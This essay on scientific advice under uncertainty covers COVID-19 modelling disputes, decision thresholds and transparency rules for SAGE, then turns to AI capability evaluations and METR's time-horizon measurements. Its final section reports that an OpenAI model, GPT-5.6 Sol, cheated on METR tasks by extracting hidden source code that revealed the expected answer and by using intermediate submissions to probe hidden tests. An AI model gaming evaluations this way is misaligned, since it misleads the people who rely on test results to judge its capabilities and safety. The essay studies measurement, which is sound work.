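Lipsitch had the better argument about the danger. Ioannidis's illustration of 10,000 American deaths was low mainly because he supposed that only 1% of Americans would be infected, and he gave no reason for expecting the epidemic to stop there. In his most pessimistic scenario, 60% of the world's population caught the virus. Applying that share to 330 million Americans gives very different results, even with his own lowest and middle death rates:

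330 million × 0.60 × 0.05% ≈ 100,000 deaths

330 million × 0.60 × 0.3% ≈ 600,000 deaths

Ioannidis had a stronger argument about distancing measures. Lipsitch did not estimate the harm that long-term distancing would do, and he conceded that months or years of it was hard to imagine, but he saw overwhelmed hospitals as the only alternative.

A government can test random samples during a lockdown, so the surveys that Ioannidis wanted were not a reason to delay. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller made a similar point in a May 2020 essay in Boston Review. In *Coronavirus*, Dinerstein quotes his advice to respond by "acting with one hand while collecting more information with the other".

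### How likely a threat has to be

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to act on it, because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real. Let *H* be the extra harm from delay if it is real, and *C* the cost of needless measures if it is not. Compared with the best choice in each case, the losses are:

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
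|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | C |
| Wait | H | 0 |

Waiting has an expected loss of p·H and acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p)·C. A government that wants the smaller expected loss should therefore act now if

p·H > (1 − p)·C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that delay would do four times as much harm as needless measures. The government should then act if the probability that measures are needed exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, which means acting even if there is a 79% chance of a false alarm. If needless measures would instead do four times as much harm as delay, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

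Ioannidis thought *C* might be enormous, writing that lockdowns lasting months or years could put billions of lives at risk. Lipsitch stressed *H*, because demand for intensive care lags infections by about three weeks, so a government that waits until hospitals are full acts too late. *H* is larger when infections double faster.

The rule leaves out a good deal. It treats waiting as certain to settle the question, but a government may wait for a study and learn nothing useful. Suppose that the study has only a chance *q* of giving a clear answer, and that the government will impose the measures anyway if it is still in doubt. Waiting then avoids needless measures only if the study succeeds, and the threshold becomes

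p > q·C / (q·C + H)

If there is a 50% chance of a clear answer, the 20% threshold falls to 11% and the 80% threshold to 67%. Waiting is most valuable when a decisive answer is likely to come soon. Ioannidis himself complained that most countries could not yet test large numbers of people, so the surveys he wanted probably would not have arrived quickly.

The size of *C* depends on how easily a government can reverse its measures. If eight weeks of needless lockdown would do four times as much harm as delay, the threshold is 80%. If the government can discover its mistake and lift the lockdown after one week, doing an eighth of the harm, the threshold falls to 33%. However, bankrupt shops will not reopen when the lockdown ends, and frightened people may stay at home. Deaths caused by delay are irreversible too, so irreversibility is not always a reason to wait.

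*C* and *H* are also totals, so they don't show who bears the burden. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to elderly people than to children, so closing primary schools burdens children mainly to protect other people, and whether that is fair does not depend on *p*.

Nobody had a reliable value of *p* in March 2020. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, point out that the usual methods for weighing risks need probabilities, which may not be available. Many alternative decision rules exist, but choosing between them creates another uncertainty. The threshold reduces this problem because a minister only needs to know whether *p* is above or below it. In the example with a threshold of 20%, an adviser who puts *p* at 40% and one who puts it at 90% can agree to act.

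### The duty to justify coercion

Some philosophers object to treating a lockdown as just one harm to be weighed against others. In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (2020), Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that a government has to justify severe restrictions on liberty with good evidence. They accepted that a lockdown could be justified in principle, but argued that governments had not met this burden, either when they imposed the lockdowns or while they kept them in place. By this reasoning, a lockdown imposed without good evidence wrongs people even if it turns out to have been the right policy, just as a court that convicts someone on a hunch wrongs the defendant even if he turns out to be guilty.

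Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White replied in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021) that the factual claims behind the accusation were poorly supported. These included the claims that the early projections were inadequate, that epidemiologists were biased and that there was too little evidence that lockdowns worked. Van Basshuysen and White still considered it an open question whether the lockdowns were justified.

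Who wins this exchange depends on who has the burden of proof. If a government must show that its coercion is justified, it has failed as long as the question is open. But Winsberg and his co-authors were accusing leaders of violating a duty, and if the accuser must prove the case, their accusation fails for the same reason.

The decision rule can include some of their concern. Suppose that delay would do four times as much harm as needless measures, and that counting coercion as bad in itself doubles the harm of those measures. The threshold then rises from 20% to 33%, which is still far from near certainty. A defender of the duty could reply that a government may not trade a wrong done to some people against benefits to others, in which case the calculation does not apply.

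Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, warns against overstating the importance of a single model. Many models supported the claim that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals, as did the news from Lombardy and Wuhan. This is a good argument for acting quickly but a weaker one for compulsion. Nobody had good evidence in March 2020 about how much a legal order would add to official advice, and later studies have not settled the question. The case for requiring evidence also gets stronger over time, because a government that extends a lockdown has had weeks to collect data.

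### Whether advisers should recommend a policy

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, focuses more on what scientists should tell ministers. He distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which describes what would follow from each option, from "normatively heavy" advice, which recommends one. Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE did not recommend policy. Yet on 16 March, the modelling committee SPI-M-O agreed that the government should add general social distancing and school closures to its other measures as soon as practical.

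Such advice mixes science with values. Anyone who prefers long school closures to overwhelmed hospitals needs to know how well closures work and decide how much education matters compared with health. Birch thinks ministers should normally make these judgements because voters can remove them. He sees an "accountability gap" when scientists recommend a policy and ministers say they followed the science, because nobody then answers to the public for the values behind it.

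He makes an exception for grave emergencies, drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders may break ordinary moral rules to avert a catastrophe. Advisers may recommend a single policy if:

- they justifiably believe that it is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome;
- presenting it neutrally among other options would not reliably lead ministers to choose it;
- the outcome would be so catastrophic that preventing it matters more than leaving the choice to accountable politicians.

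Birch believes the situation in mid-March met these conditions. He also applies them to September 2020, when SAGE gave the government a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown and the closure of bars and restaurants. The government adopted only the advice to work from home and added weaker measures of its own. These measures did not bring R below 1, and a second national lockdown followed. Birch argues that if SAGE had recommended the whole list, ministers would have had to follow the advice or openly reject it.

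But mistaken advisers also believe they are justified. On 5 March, SAGE supported a limited package of measures, partly because it expected stronger ones to cause a disastrous second wave. Birch replies that this belief was not justified, since SAGE had considered too few options. That is easier to see in hindsight, and an adviser making a similar mistake in another emergency would feel just as entitled to recommend a policy.

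Another of his proposals would reduce this danger. Advisers who recommend a policy should also describe the circumstances in which ministers would seriously regret following it. For school closures, they might say that closing schools would harm children needlessly if mild infections had already produced herd immunity, and explain why this was very unlikely. For the strategy of 5 March, they would have had to mention the tens of thousands of deaths that earlier suppression might prevent. A minister could then decide whether the risk was acceptable.

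### Pessimism as a value judgement

Scientists make value judgements when they choose their assumptions, even if they recommend no policy. Thorén and Gerlee note that a modeller who is unsure about a number can use a best guess, a range or an extreme value. Choosing a pessimistic value means preferring the risk of a false alarm to the risk of missing a catastrophe. Such choices involve what philosophers call "inductive risk", the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a scientific claim. The amount of evidence needed to accept or reject a claim depends partly on how much harm each error would do.

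This caution can be reasonable, but a minister who does not know about it may count it twice. Suppose modellers think there is a 15% chance that the threat is real, but say 30% to be safe. If delay would do four times as much harm as needless measures, the minister's threshold for acting is 20%, which already allows for the greater harm of delay. The minister therefore acts on the reported 30%, when the modellers' honest estimate of 15% would have led to waiting.

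The cautious assumption is not always obvious. Birch examined the "reasonable worst case" that SAGE used for planning in early March. It pessimistically assumed that 80% of the population would be infected and 1% of those people would die. But the draft of 4 March put R0 at 2.4, although a study in *The Lancet* had already estimated 2.7 and researchers at Los Alamos had suggested 4.7 to 6.6. SAGE was also too optimistic in expecting surveillance to detect an epidemic 9–11 weeks before its peak.

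SAGE's planning also assumed that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive in time. This seemingly cautious assumption counted against suppression, because without a vaccine, suppressing the virus only postpones the epidemic, perhaps to a worse season. If a vaccine is coming, suppression can save people who would otherwise die before it arrives. British planners assumed that preparing for the worst case would also prepare them for milder ones, but Birch shows that this fails when a milder case calls for a different strategy.

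Birch doubts that governments can solve this problem in a pandemic by finding a policy that gives acceptable results in every realistic scenario, because unexpected developments can favour either suppressing the virus or letting it spread. A vaccine would make people regret having let it spread, while a deadlier variant might make them regret not having built up immunity earlier. Somebody has to choose which possibilities to plan for, and Birch wants advisers to tell ministers which ones they have set aside.

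Politicians can also influence the assumptions. The worst-case scenario drawn up in summer 2020, which ministers agreed, assumed that unspecified measures would hold R at about 1 from mid-September until the end of October. The government took no measures strong enough to do this. Birch argues that ministers may tell modellers which measures they are willing to introduce, but should not tell them how well those measures will work.

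Some omissions have little to do with policy. According to Thorén and Gerlee, modellers may leave something out because it is outside their expertise, because it would make the model unstable or because the software cannot represent it. The choice of model also affects how certain the results appear. A simple model typically produces narrower intervals than a flexible one because it has fewer adjustable numbers to estimate from the same data. A minister could take a narrow interval as a sign that the epidemic is well understood when it may only reflect the model's simplicity.

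### What modellers think and what their models produce

Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, argues that scientists should not present raw model outputs to policymakers as direct projections. He compares a model to a map, which is useful only to someone who knows how its symbols relate to the ground. The 510,000 deaths in Report 9 occurred in a simulated Britain without care homes or essential workers. To apply that figure to the real country, a reader needs to know how much those omissions might change it.

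Report 9 did vary some of its inputs, including R0, but the resulting range of deaths assumes that the model's structure is right. In Nguyen's view, the warning on the government's website that the results were illustrative did not solve this problem either, because readers could learn from it that the results were uncertain but not how uncertain.

His slogan for modellers is "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". He wants them to acknowledge that the model itself may be wrong, say how this affects what they expect in the real world, and explain their reasoning.

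His example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its fifth report projected warming of 2.6–4.8°C by the end of the century under one high-emissions scenario. That range covered 90% of the spread in the models' results. The scientists knew that the models shared simplifications and biases, so they called the range only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and how well different sources agree.

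SPI-M-O came closer to this than Report 9 did. On 16 March, it called the milder measures "very unlikely" to prevent critical care from being overwhelmed, and thought that adding general distancing and school closures would "likely" control the epidemic. But it did not define these terms or explain how it had combined the four papers on which it based these judgments.

Imperial could have done something similar without new data. It could have expressed high confidence that mitigation would exceed intensive care capacity unless people cut their contacts far more than the government asked, because its mitigation scenarios exceeded that capacity many times over even with a much lower infection fatality rate. It could have expressed low confidence in its estimates of how well social distancing worked, since it had told SAGE three weeks earlier that it had no reliable ones. Ministers would have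 learned more from those two statements than from another table of exact death tolls.

Nguyen considers the objection that modellers were short of time, and replies that they needed only to describe the known limits of their models. Statistical methods can estimate a model's error by comparing its results with observations, but there were too few observations in mid-March. Another objection is that an expert's adjustment is subjective and, unlike a computer program, can't be rerun. Nguyen answers that the modellers' choices had already shaped the program, and that an adjustment with stated reasons is at least open to criticism.

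A more worrying objection is that careful qualifications might have weakened the call to act. Nguyen points out, however, that experts can often give a wider range with more confidence. A minister told with high confidence to expect between 200,000 and 700,000 deaths would have had as much reason to act as one told to expect 510,000.

Nguyen's proposal that experts say what they think still depends on how good their judgement is. Ferguson did this when he told MPs in March 2020 that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000, and he was wrong. If he had also stated how many people he believed were already infected, other scientists could have challenged that assumption before the death toll cast doubt on it.

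## How transparency rules and practice changed after 2020

In March 2020, other scientists often could not challenge a modeller's assumptions because they could not see them. SAGE's minutes were secret, Imperial had not released the code behind Report 9, and the forecast hub that would later score American teams did not exist. Openness can mean publishing the advice that ministers receive, the code and data behind it, its assumptions and uncertainty, or the modellers' past accuracy, and progress on these has been very uneven since 2020.

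### Advice to ministers

Before the pandemic, the government normally published SAGE's papers and minutes only after an emergency had ended. Vallance told the inquiry that the Cabinet Office kept to this practice at first, partly to protect security and ministers' freedom to consider options in private. He thought SAGE should have published from the beginning, and he started the process that led to publication.

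Meanwhile, ministers were citing advice that the public could not read. Hallett notes that they used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. That spring, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE. Susan Michie of University College London told the inquiry that the main reason for creating the group was SAGE's initial secrecy.

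The UK government released a first batch of SAGE papers on 20 March and a second on 30 March. On 4 May it named the participants who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it published the minutes, by then covering 34 meetings, according to Research Professional News' *Details from Covid-19 expert meetings made public by government*. In the publication scheme issued that day, *Coronavirus response* (2020), the government promised to release future minutes and papers within a month, and Hallett says in practice they usually appeared within two weeks. The government had published 684 papers and minutes by 30 April 2021, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*.

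In October 2021, two committees of MPs recommended releasing SAGE's advice within 24 hours and its minutes and papers within 48, so that other scientists could challenge them quickly. The government refused in June 2022, saying that its weekly publication cycle was as fast as was reasonable (Research Professional News, *Speedier public release would "ultimately delay the provision of science advice"*).

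The difference between a day or two and a month matters a great deal when infections double every four days. SAGE's meeting of 13 March 2020, at which NHS representatives said that hospitals could not cope, shows what each rule would have meant:

| Rule | Minutes of 13 March public by |
|---|---|
| What happened | 29 May |
| One month (the scheme of May 2020) | 13 April |
| Two weeks (usual practice after that) | 27 March |
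| One week (roughly the practice in 2022) | 20 March |
| 48 hours (the MPs' proposal) | 15 March |

Even under the two-week rule, the minutes would have come out after the lockdown began. Under the MPs' rule, they would have come out eight days before it, giving outsiders time to dispute SAGE's unanimous view that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak.

### Recommendation 4 and the government's reply

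The fourth of Hallett's 19 recommendations is about publication. The UK Government (2026) replied to it in March 2026, relying mainly on guidance it had issued in December 2024.

| | Recommendation 4 | The government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice and minutes | Publish routinely | Publish "as and when appropriate" |
| Economic and social advice | Publish routinely | No specific commitment |
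| Timing | At the earliest opportunity | "Endeavour" to publish as soon as practicable |
| Exceptions | Good reasons, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality or legal privilege | Also cases where sharing advice could cause harm, as judged by "the government of the day" |

The reply accepts the principle of openness about science but meets only part of the recommendation. Under it, a future government could consider the maturity of the advice and the state of public opinion when deciding whether to publish. Almost all of SAGE's advice in February and early March 2020 was immature, so a government could have withheld Imperial's paper of 25 February, with its admittedly unreliable estimates, when outside criticism would have been most useful.

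The UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) says that the evidence behind decisions should be published, but that exemptions in freedom of information law, including one for policy development, may apply. Because SAGE exists to inform policy, that exemption could cover a great deal. The guidance also sets no deadline for publication, which makes it weaker, as written, than the scheme of May 2020. The UK Government (2024) described it as "not a substantive update" and promised a full review once the relevant parts of the inquiry had finished.

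In the government's defence, Hallett set no deadline either, and the exceptions she listed were only examples. She also reports that the Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE's secretariat, has internal guidance to publish from the start of an emergency, as soon as practically possible. But much of the government's reply describes a website on preparing for emergencies and scripts of health advice for a national power cut, which tell people what to do without showing them what advisers told ministers.

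The most important gap in the 2024 guidance is economic advice, which it leaves to the Treasury. Hallett found that publishing the scientific papers alone could have given the false impression that ministers considered nothing else. Publishing the economic advice would also have shown how little there was. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that the Treasury had no estimate of the jobs or economic activity that would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

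Practice also varied within the UK. Wales published nearly all its advisory group's documents from May 2020. The Scottish group published short summaries from the start but full minutes only from November, and it kept nearly all its advisory papers private. Northern Ireland's group did not publish its minutes or even give them to the ministers who made the decisions.

### Code and data

In May 2020, Michael Barton and colleagues published a letter in Science, *Call for transparency of COVID-19 models*. They could not require anyone to comply, but they urged everyone modelling the pandemic to put their code in a trusted public repository as soon as possible, along with their parameter values, a description of the data the model needed and any existing documentation.

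The best evidence of how modellers responded is *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* (Zavalis and Ioannidis, 2022), which used a program to search 1,338 open-access papers from 2019 and 2021 for statements that their authors had shared code or data. Ioannidis was already a prominent critic of COVID-19 forecasting, but the automated search left little room for his opinions to affect the count.

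| Papers | Shared code | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17.6% | 27.3% |
| 2021, on COVID-19 | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| 2021, on other subjects | 14.1% | 24.3% |

In 2021, COVID-19 modellers shared code considerably more often than other infectious disease modellers. This may reflect appeals like Barton's, the public argument over CovidSim, or the kind of people who took up COVID-19 modelling. Across the whole field, code sharing did not clearly improve, and data sharing did not improve.

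The program made mistakes, so Zavalis and Ioannidis checked about a tenth of its answers by hand and corrected the totals. For each kind of sharing, the corrected share is the share of papers the program flagged, multiplied by how often a flag was right, plus the share it did not flag, multiplied by how often that was wrong:

Code: 0.215 × 0.828 + 0.785 × 0.104 ≈ 26%

Data: 0.248 × 0.879 + 0.752 × 0.257 ≈ 41%

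The correction for data is large because the program missed many papers that gave a link in a figure or in unusual wording. Nearly half of the 41% comes from a hand check of 101 papers, which found 26 that the program had missed, so the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower. The estimate for code is fairly close to what Henderson and colleagues found in their random sample.

Influential models did better. Mohammad Jalali and colleagues checked 29 prominent COVID-19 models against 27 transparency criteria in 2020. About half did not share their code and a quarter did not report their equations, although most reported uncertainty well. Henderson and colleagues found about the same rate of code sharing among the most cited papers. *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* gives Jalali's figure for data sharing as 60%, and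 found that over 70% of the publications in its own sample provided data, but fewer shared code.

Journals can influence how much authors share. Zavalis and Ioannidis found that 55% of the papers in PLOS One, which requires authors to make their data available, shared data, compared with about 23% in journals outside the three largest in the sample. The difference for code was smaller, at 26% compared with 21%. A rule about data therefore seems to increase data sharing but have little effect on code sharing, though authors who are willing to share data may also prefer that journal. Rules can also be easy to satisfy. One criticism in the study of the reproducibility checklist is that many journals accept a statement that data and code are available from the authors "on reasonable request".

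All these audits count published papers, but ministers often act on work that has not appeared in a journal. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* describes code sharing in the field as "still in its infancy" and says that, when code informs policy, the need to share it goes beyond what journals require. Members of the modelling committee rapidly reviewed each other's methods and data, but the reports they worked from were only sometimes detailed. The 2024 guidance's publication rules cover SAGE's minutes, papers and other products, but do not mention the code behind them. In the next emergency, a team could still publish its projections weeks before its code, as Imperial did in March 2020.

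### Assumptions and uncertainty

A reader can have a model's code and still not know which of its assumptions matter. In June 2020, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a manifesto in Nature, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, that was mostly about this problem. They asked modellers to:

- test how uncertainty in all the assumptions together affects the results;
- avoid adding complexity that the data cannot support;
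- admit that the choice of model reflects interests and values;
- consider the harm that a misleadingly precise number can do;
- say what they do not know.

Report 9 varied only a few inputs, so it would have done badly on the first of these. But compliance with the manifesto is hard to measure, since two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a modeller had been humble enough.

Checklists are easier to audit. EPIFORGE, which Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, introduced, was the first for epidemic forecasting. A panel of 46 modellers and users of models scored each proposed item from 1 to 10 over several rounds, and items with an average of 8 or more went straight into the checklist. It has 19 items:

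| Subject | What a paper should report |
|---|---|
| Purpose and methods | That it is a forecast or prediction; its purpose and targets; its full methods; whether the authors made the forecast in real time or afterwards |
| Data | The source; the data, or a reason for withholding them; how the authors processed them |
| Model | The type of model and its assumptions; the code, or a reason for withholding it |
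| Evaluation | How the authors validated the model; how they measured accuracy; a comparison with a benchmark; how far ahead they forecast and why; the uncertainty |
| Use | A plain-language summary; a time-stamped version of the results; weaknesses; implications for public health; whether the results apply to other populations |

Several checklist items address faults that became obvious in 2020. For example, modellers have to justify how far ahead they forecast, so they have to consider whether their method works at that range. IHME's bell curve was a poor guide to deaths months ahead. But authors can satisfy the checklist without sharing code if they give a reason. Pollett and colleagues accept intellectual property as a possible reason, as well as the worry that people will run a program without understanding its limits.

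The EPIFORGE panel held its last meeting in January 2020, so its checklist was also not a response to the pandemic. The checklist came out in October 2021, long after the most urgent decisions. It is mainly for forecasts, whereas governments deciding on lockdowns mostly used scenarios. Pollett and colleagues say only that many of the same principles may be useful for scenarios.

The evidence on how well forecasters comply with EPIFORGE is indirect. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which examines maps of the risk from mosquito-borne viruses, turned EPIFORGE into a score out of 18, so at least some reviewers use it to grade papers. Of the 19 forecasting studies reviewed in *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, only three explicitly reported testing their model on a later period than the one used to build it. Validation is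 one of EPIFORGE's items, but some of those studies may predate the checklist. *Adherence of SARS‐CoV‐2 Seroepidemiologic Studies to the ROSES‐S Reporting Guideline* found that the typical study followed 48% of the items in a similar guideline for COVID-19 antibody surveys. Forecasters have no stronger incentive to comply, so they probably don't do much better.

Some of SAGE's minutes rated the group's confidence in a statement, but most did not. Whitty told the inquiry that SAGE should have been more disciplined about saying "high confidence and low confidence" from the beginning. The minutes also left out minority opinions, and Woolhouse thought this gave ministers too narrow a set of options. SAGE left them out because a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had recommended giving ministers a single, unified statement.

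Hallett concluded that seeking consensus had worked well on balance. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former deputy chief medical officer, had told her that a prime minister who received several opinions would ask which expert to listen to. She still wants future minutes to state the group's level of confidence and explain the causes of uncertainty. This would address much of Woolhouse's complaint without presenting ministers with every disagreement. But she did not make it one of her 19 formal recommendations, and the government's published response concentrates on those.

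The 2024 guidance says ministers are likely to need to know how many experts agree, why others disagree and how uncertain the advice is. The government said that version contained only minor changes, so the same list was probably in force in 2020. If so, SAGE had the right rule before the pandemic but followed it only occasionally.

### Past accuracy

Few of these rules help a minister find out whether a modeller has been right before. Modellers can always point to their successes, and when they write a paper after the event, they can test many models and report the one that fitted best. Researchers can guard against this by registering a study's plan before they carry it out, as they do for clinical trials. Zavalis and Ioannidis found no registered plan for any of the 818 COVID-19 modelling papers in their sample, though they accept that registration does not suit exploratory work.

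Public repositories such as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub provide a better safeguard. They keep every forecast with its date, so anyone can score all the teams on the same targets, as Cramer and colleagues did, and include the inaccurate forecasts. A similar European hub started in March 2021.

Repositories have the best evidence behind them of the changes since 2020, because they enforce their own rules. A repository can reject a file in the wrong format, while a journal has to check whether an author's link works. Repositories are less useful for scenarios, unless they also record the assumptions precisely enough for someone to check them later.

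The US CDC also created a permanent institution, the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which it announced in August 2021 and launched in April 2022. Lipsitch, who had argued in 2020 for acting before the data were complete, was its first director for science, and Caitlin Rivers, last author on the EPIFORGE paper, was associate director. In 2023 the centre began funding a network of outside institutions to develop forecasting tools, and began publishing outlooks for the coming season of respiratory viruses. It matters that outsiders can also score an official body's predictions, because that body has an interest in how people judge them.

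### What openness costs

The government's main argument against a deadline for publishing SAGE papers was that it would slow the advice. Scientists who knew a paper would become public within 48 hours might hold it back until it was fit for publication. The risk is real, because most of SAGE's outside experts were unpaid and already working extremely long hours. Preparing code for release also takes time, as Ferguson's team found. But SAGE could reduce the problem by labelling papers as drafts. The May 2020 publication scheme already warned readers that scientists had written many papers very quickly and that later evidence had overtaken some of them.

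People may also misread the information they are given. According to the same scheme, early reports on hospital patients were easy to misinterpret because the data changed from one report to the next. In autumn 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown in England, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when those scenarios did not come true. Whitty told the inquiry that the scenarios were never meant as predictions. Ministers themselves often confused scenarios with forecasts, so secrecy would not have prevented this misunderstanding. Hallett suggests a short course on modelling for ministers and officials at the start of an emergency.

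The most serious harm was to individual scientists, many of whom suffered abuse after the government published their names. Whitty thinks scientific advice should be public by default, but warned that naming advisers could put them and their families in danger, or discourage the best people from helping. Hallett thinks ministers may have contributed to the abuse by claiming to follow the science, which implied that scientists had made the decisions. She recommended giving advisers access to support and security advice. The government says it already does this and will update advisers' terms and support by 2027.

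The May 2020 scheme let participants ask for anonymity, but names help outsiders judge whose views a committee represents. Leon Danon, a member of SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that modellers from Imperial and LSHTM dominated the committee and that its advice was less robust as a result. A committee that withholds names could still publish how many members come from each institution and which teams' models it used.

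## AI evaluations behind urgent decisions, and how they held up

AI companies run many of the tests on their own systems and largely decide how much outside testers can see and publish, even though the results could keep those systems off the market. The universities that dominated Britain's modelling committee were not selling anything that their models could have blocked in this way.

Some AI evaluations test what a system can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and others test what it tends to do, such as deceiving its users. Evaluators usually connect a language model to a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. They then give it tasks and score the results, often automatically. In an uplift study, which is slower, evaluators give some people access to an AI system and check whether they do better than people without it.

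### Thresholds and who acts on them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards apply. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical, in areas that include biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

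Anthropic has a threshold for when its AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It then let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examine the claim for 11 weeks.

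METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. AI alone would therefore make research 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, which is just short of the threshold, but the uncertainty ranges from well below the threshold to well above it. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a co-founder called this evidence proprietary and said it could have helped competitors.

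Developers are the first to act on evaluation results, since they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models and advise ministers, but AISI cannot forbid a release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, according to Mother Jones, rules on independent audits are still being developed, and groups like METR depend on company policy for access.

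### How long a task an AI can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, in most cases by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
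2. The AI attempts each task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 71 minutes. These are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. So a model with a "12-hour" horizon would still fail one time in five at tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

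The number is easy to misread. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI takes to do it, and an AI typically finishes several times faster than a person would. In a January post by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Two months later METR found a mistake of its own. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. On 3 March METR removed the penalty, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) then examined how much other reasonable choices would have changed the results. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model:

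| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, better performance gives a worse result. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that Opus 4.6 reliably failed, so there was little data to keep the shallow curve from extending too far. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

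The human times are also uncertain for the tasks that matter most. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. According to METR's later analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

METR published an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and every figure in the table falls within it. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR did better here than Report 9, which gave 510,000 deaths without an interval, but people mostly repeated the 12-hour figure.

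Another problem is that extending the time-horizon trend in a straight line treats every doubling as equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

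### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The method broke down in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its results went public. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

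| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task, succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards those attempts. The 50% horizon would then seem to be shorter than 20 hours, longer than 20 hours or exactly 20 hours, respectively. With few long tasks in the set, a handful of results like this can move the whole curve.

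None of the three treatments is simply correct. Stealing the answer does not show whether a model can do the task, so 270 hours is too high and 11.3 hours may be too low. In a test of dangerous capabilities, an underestimate is the more worrying error. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

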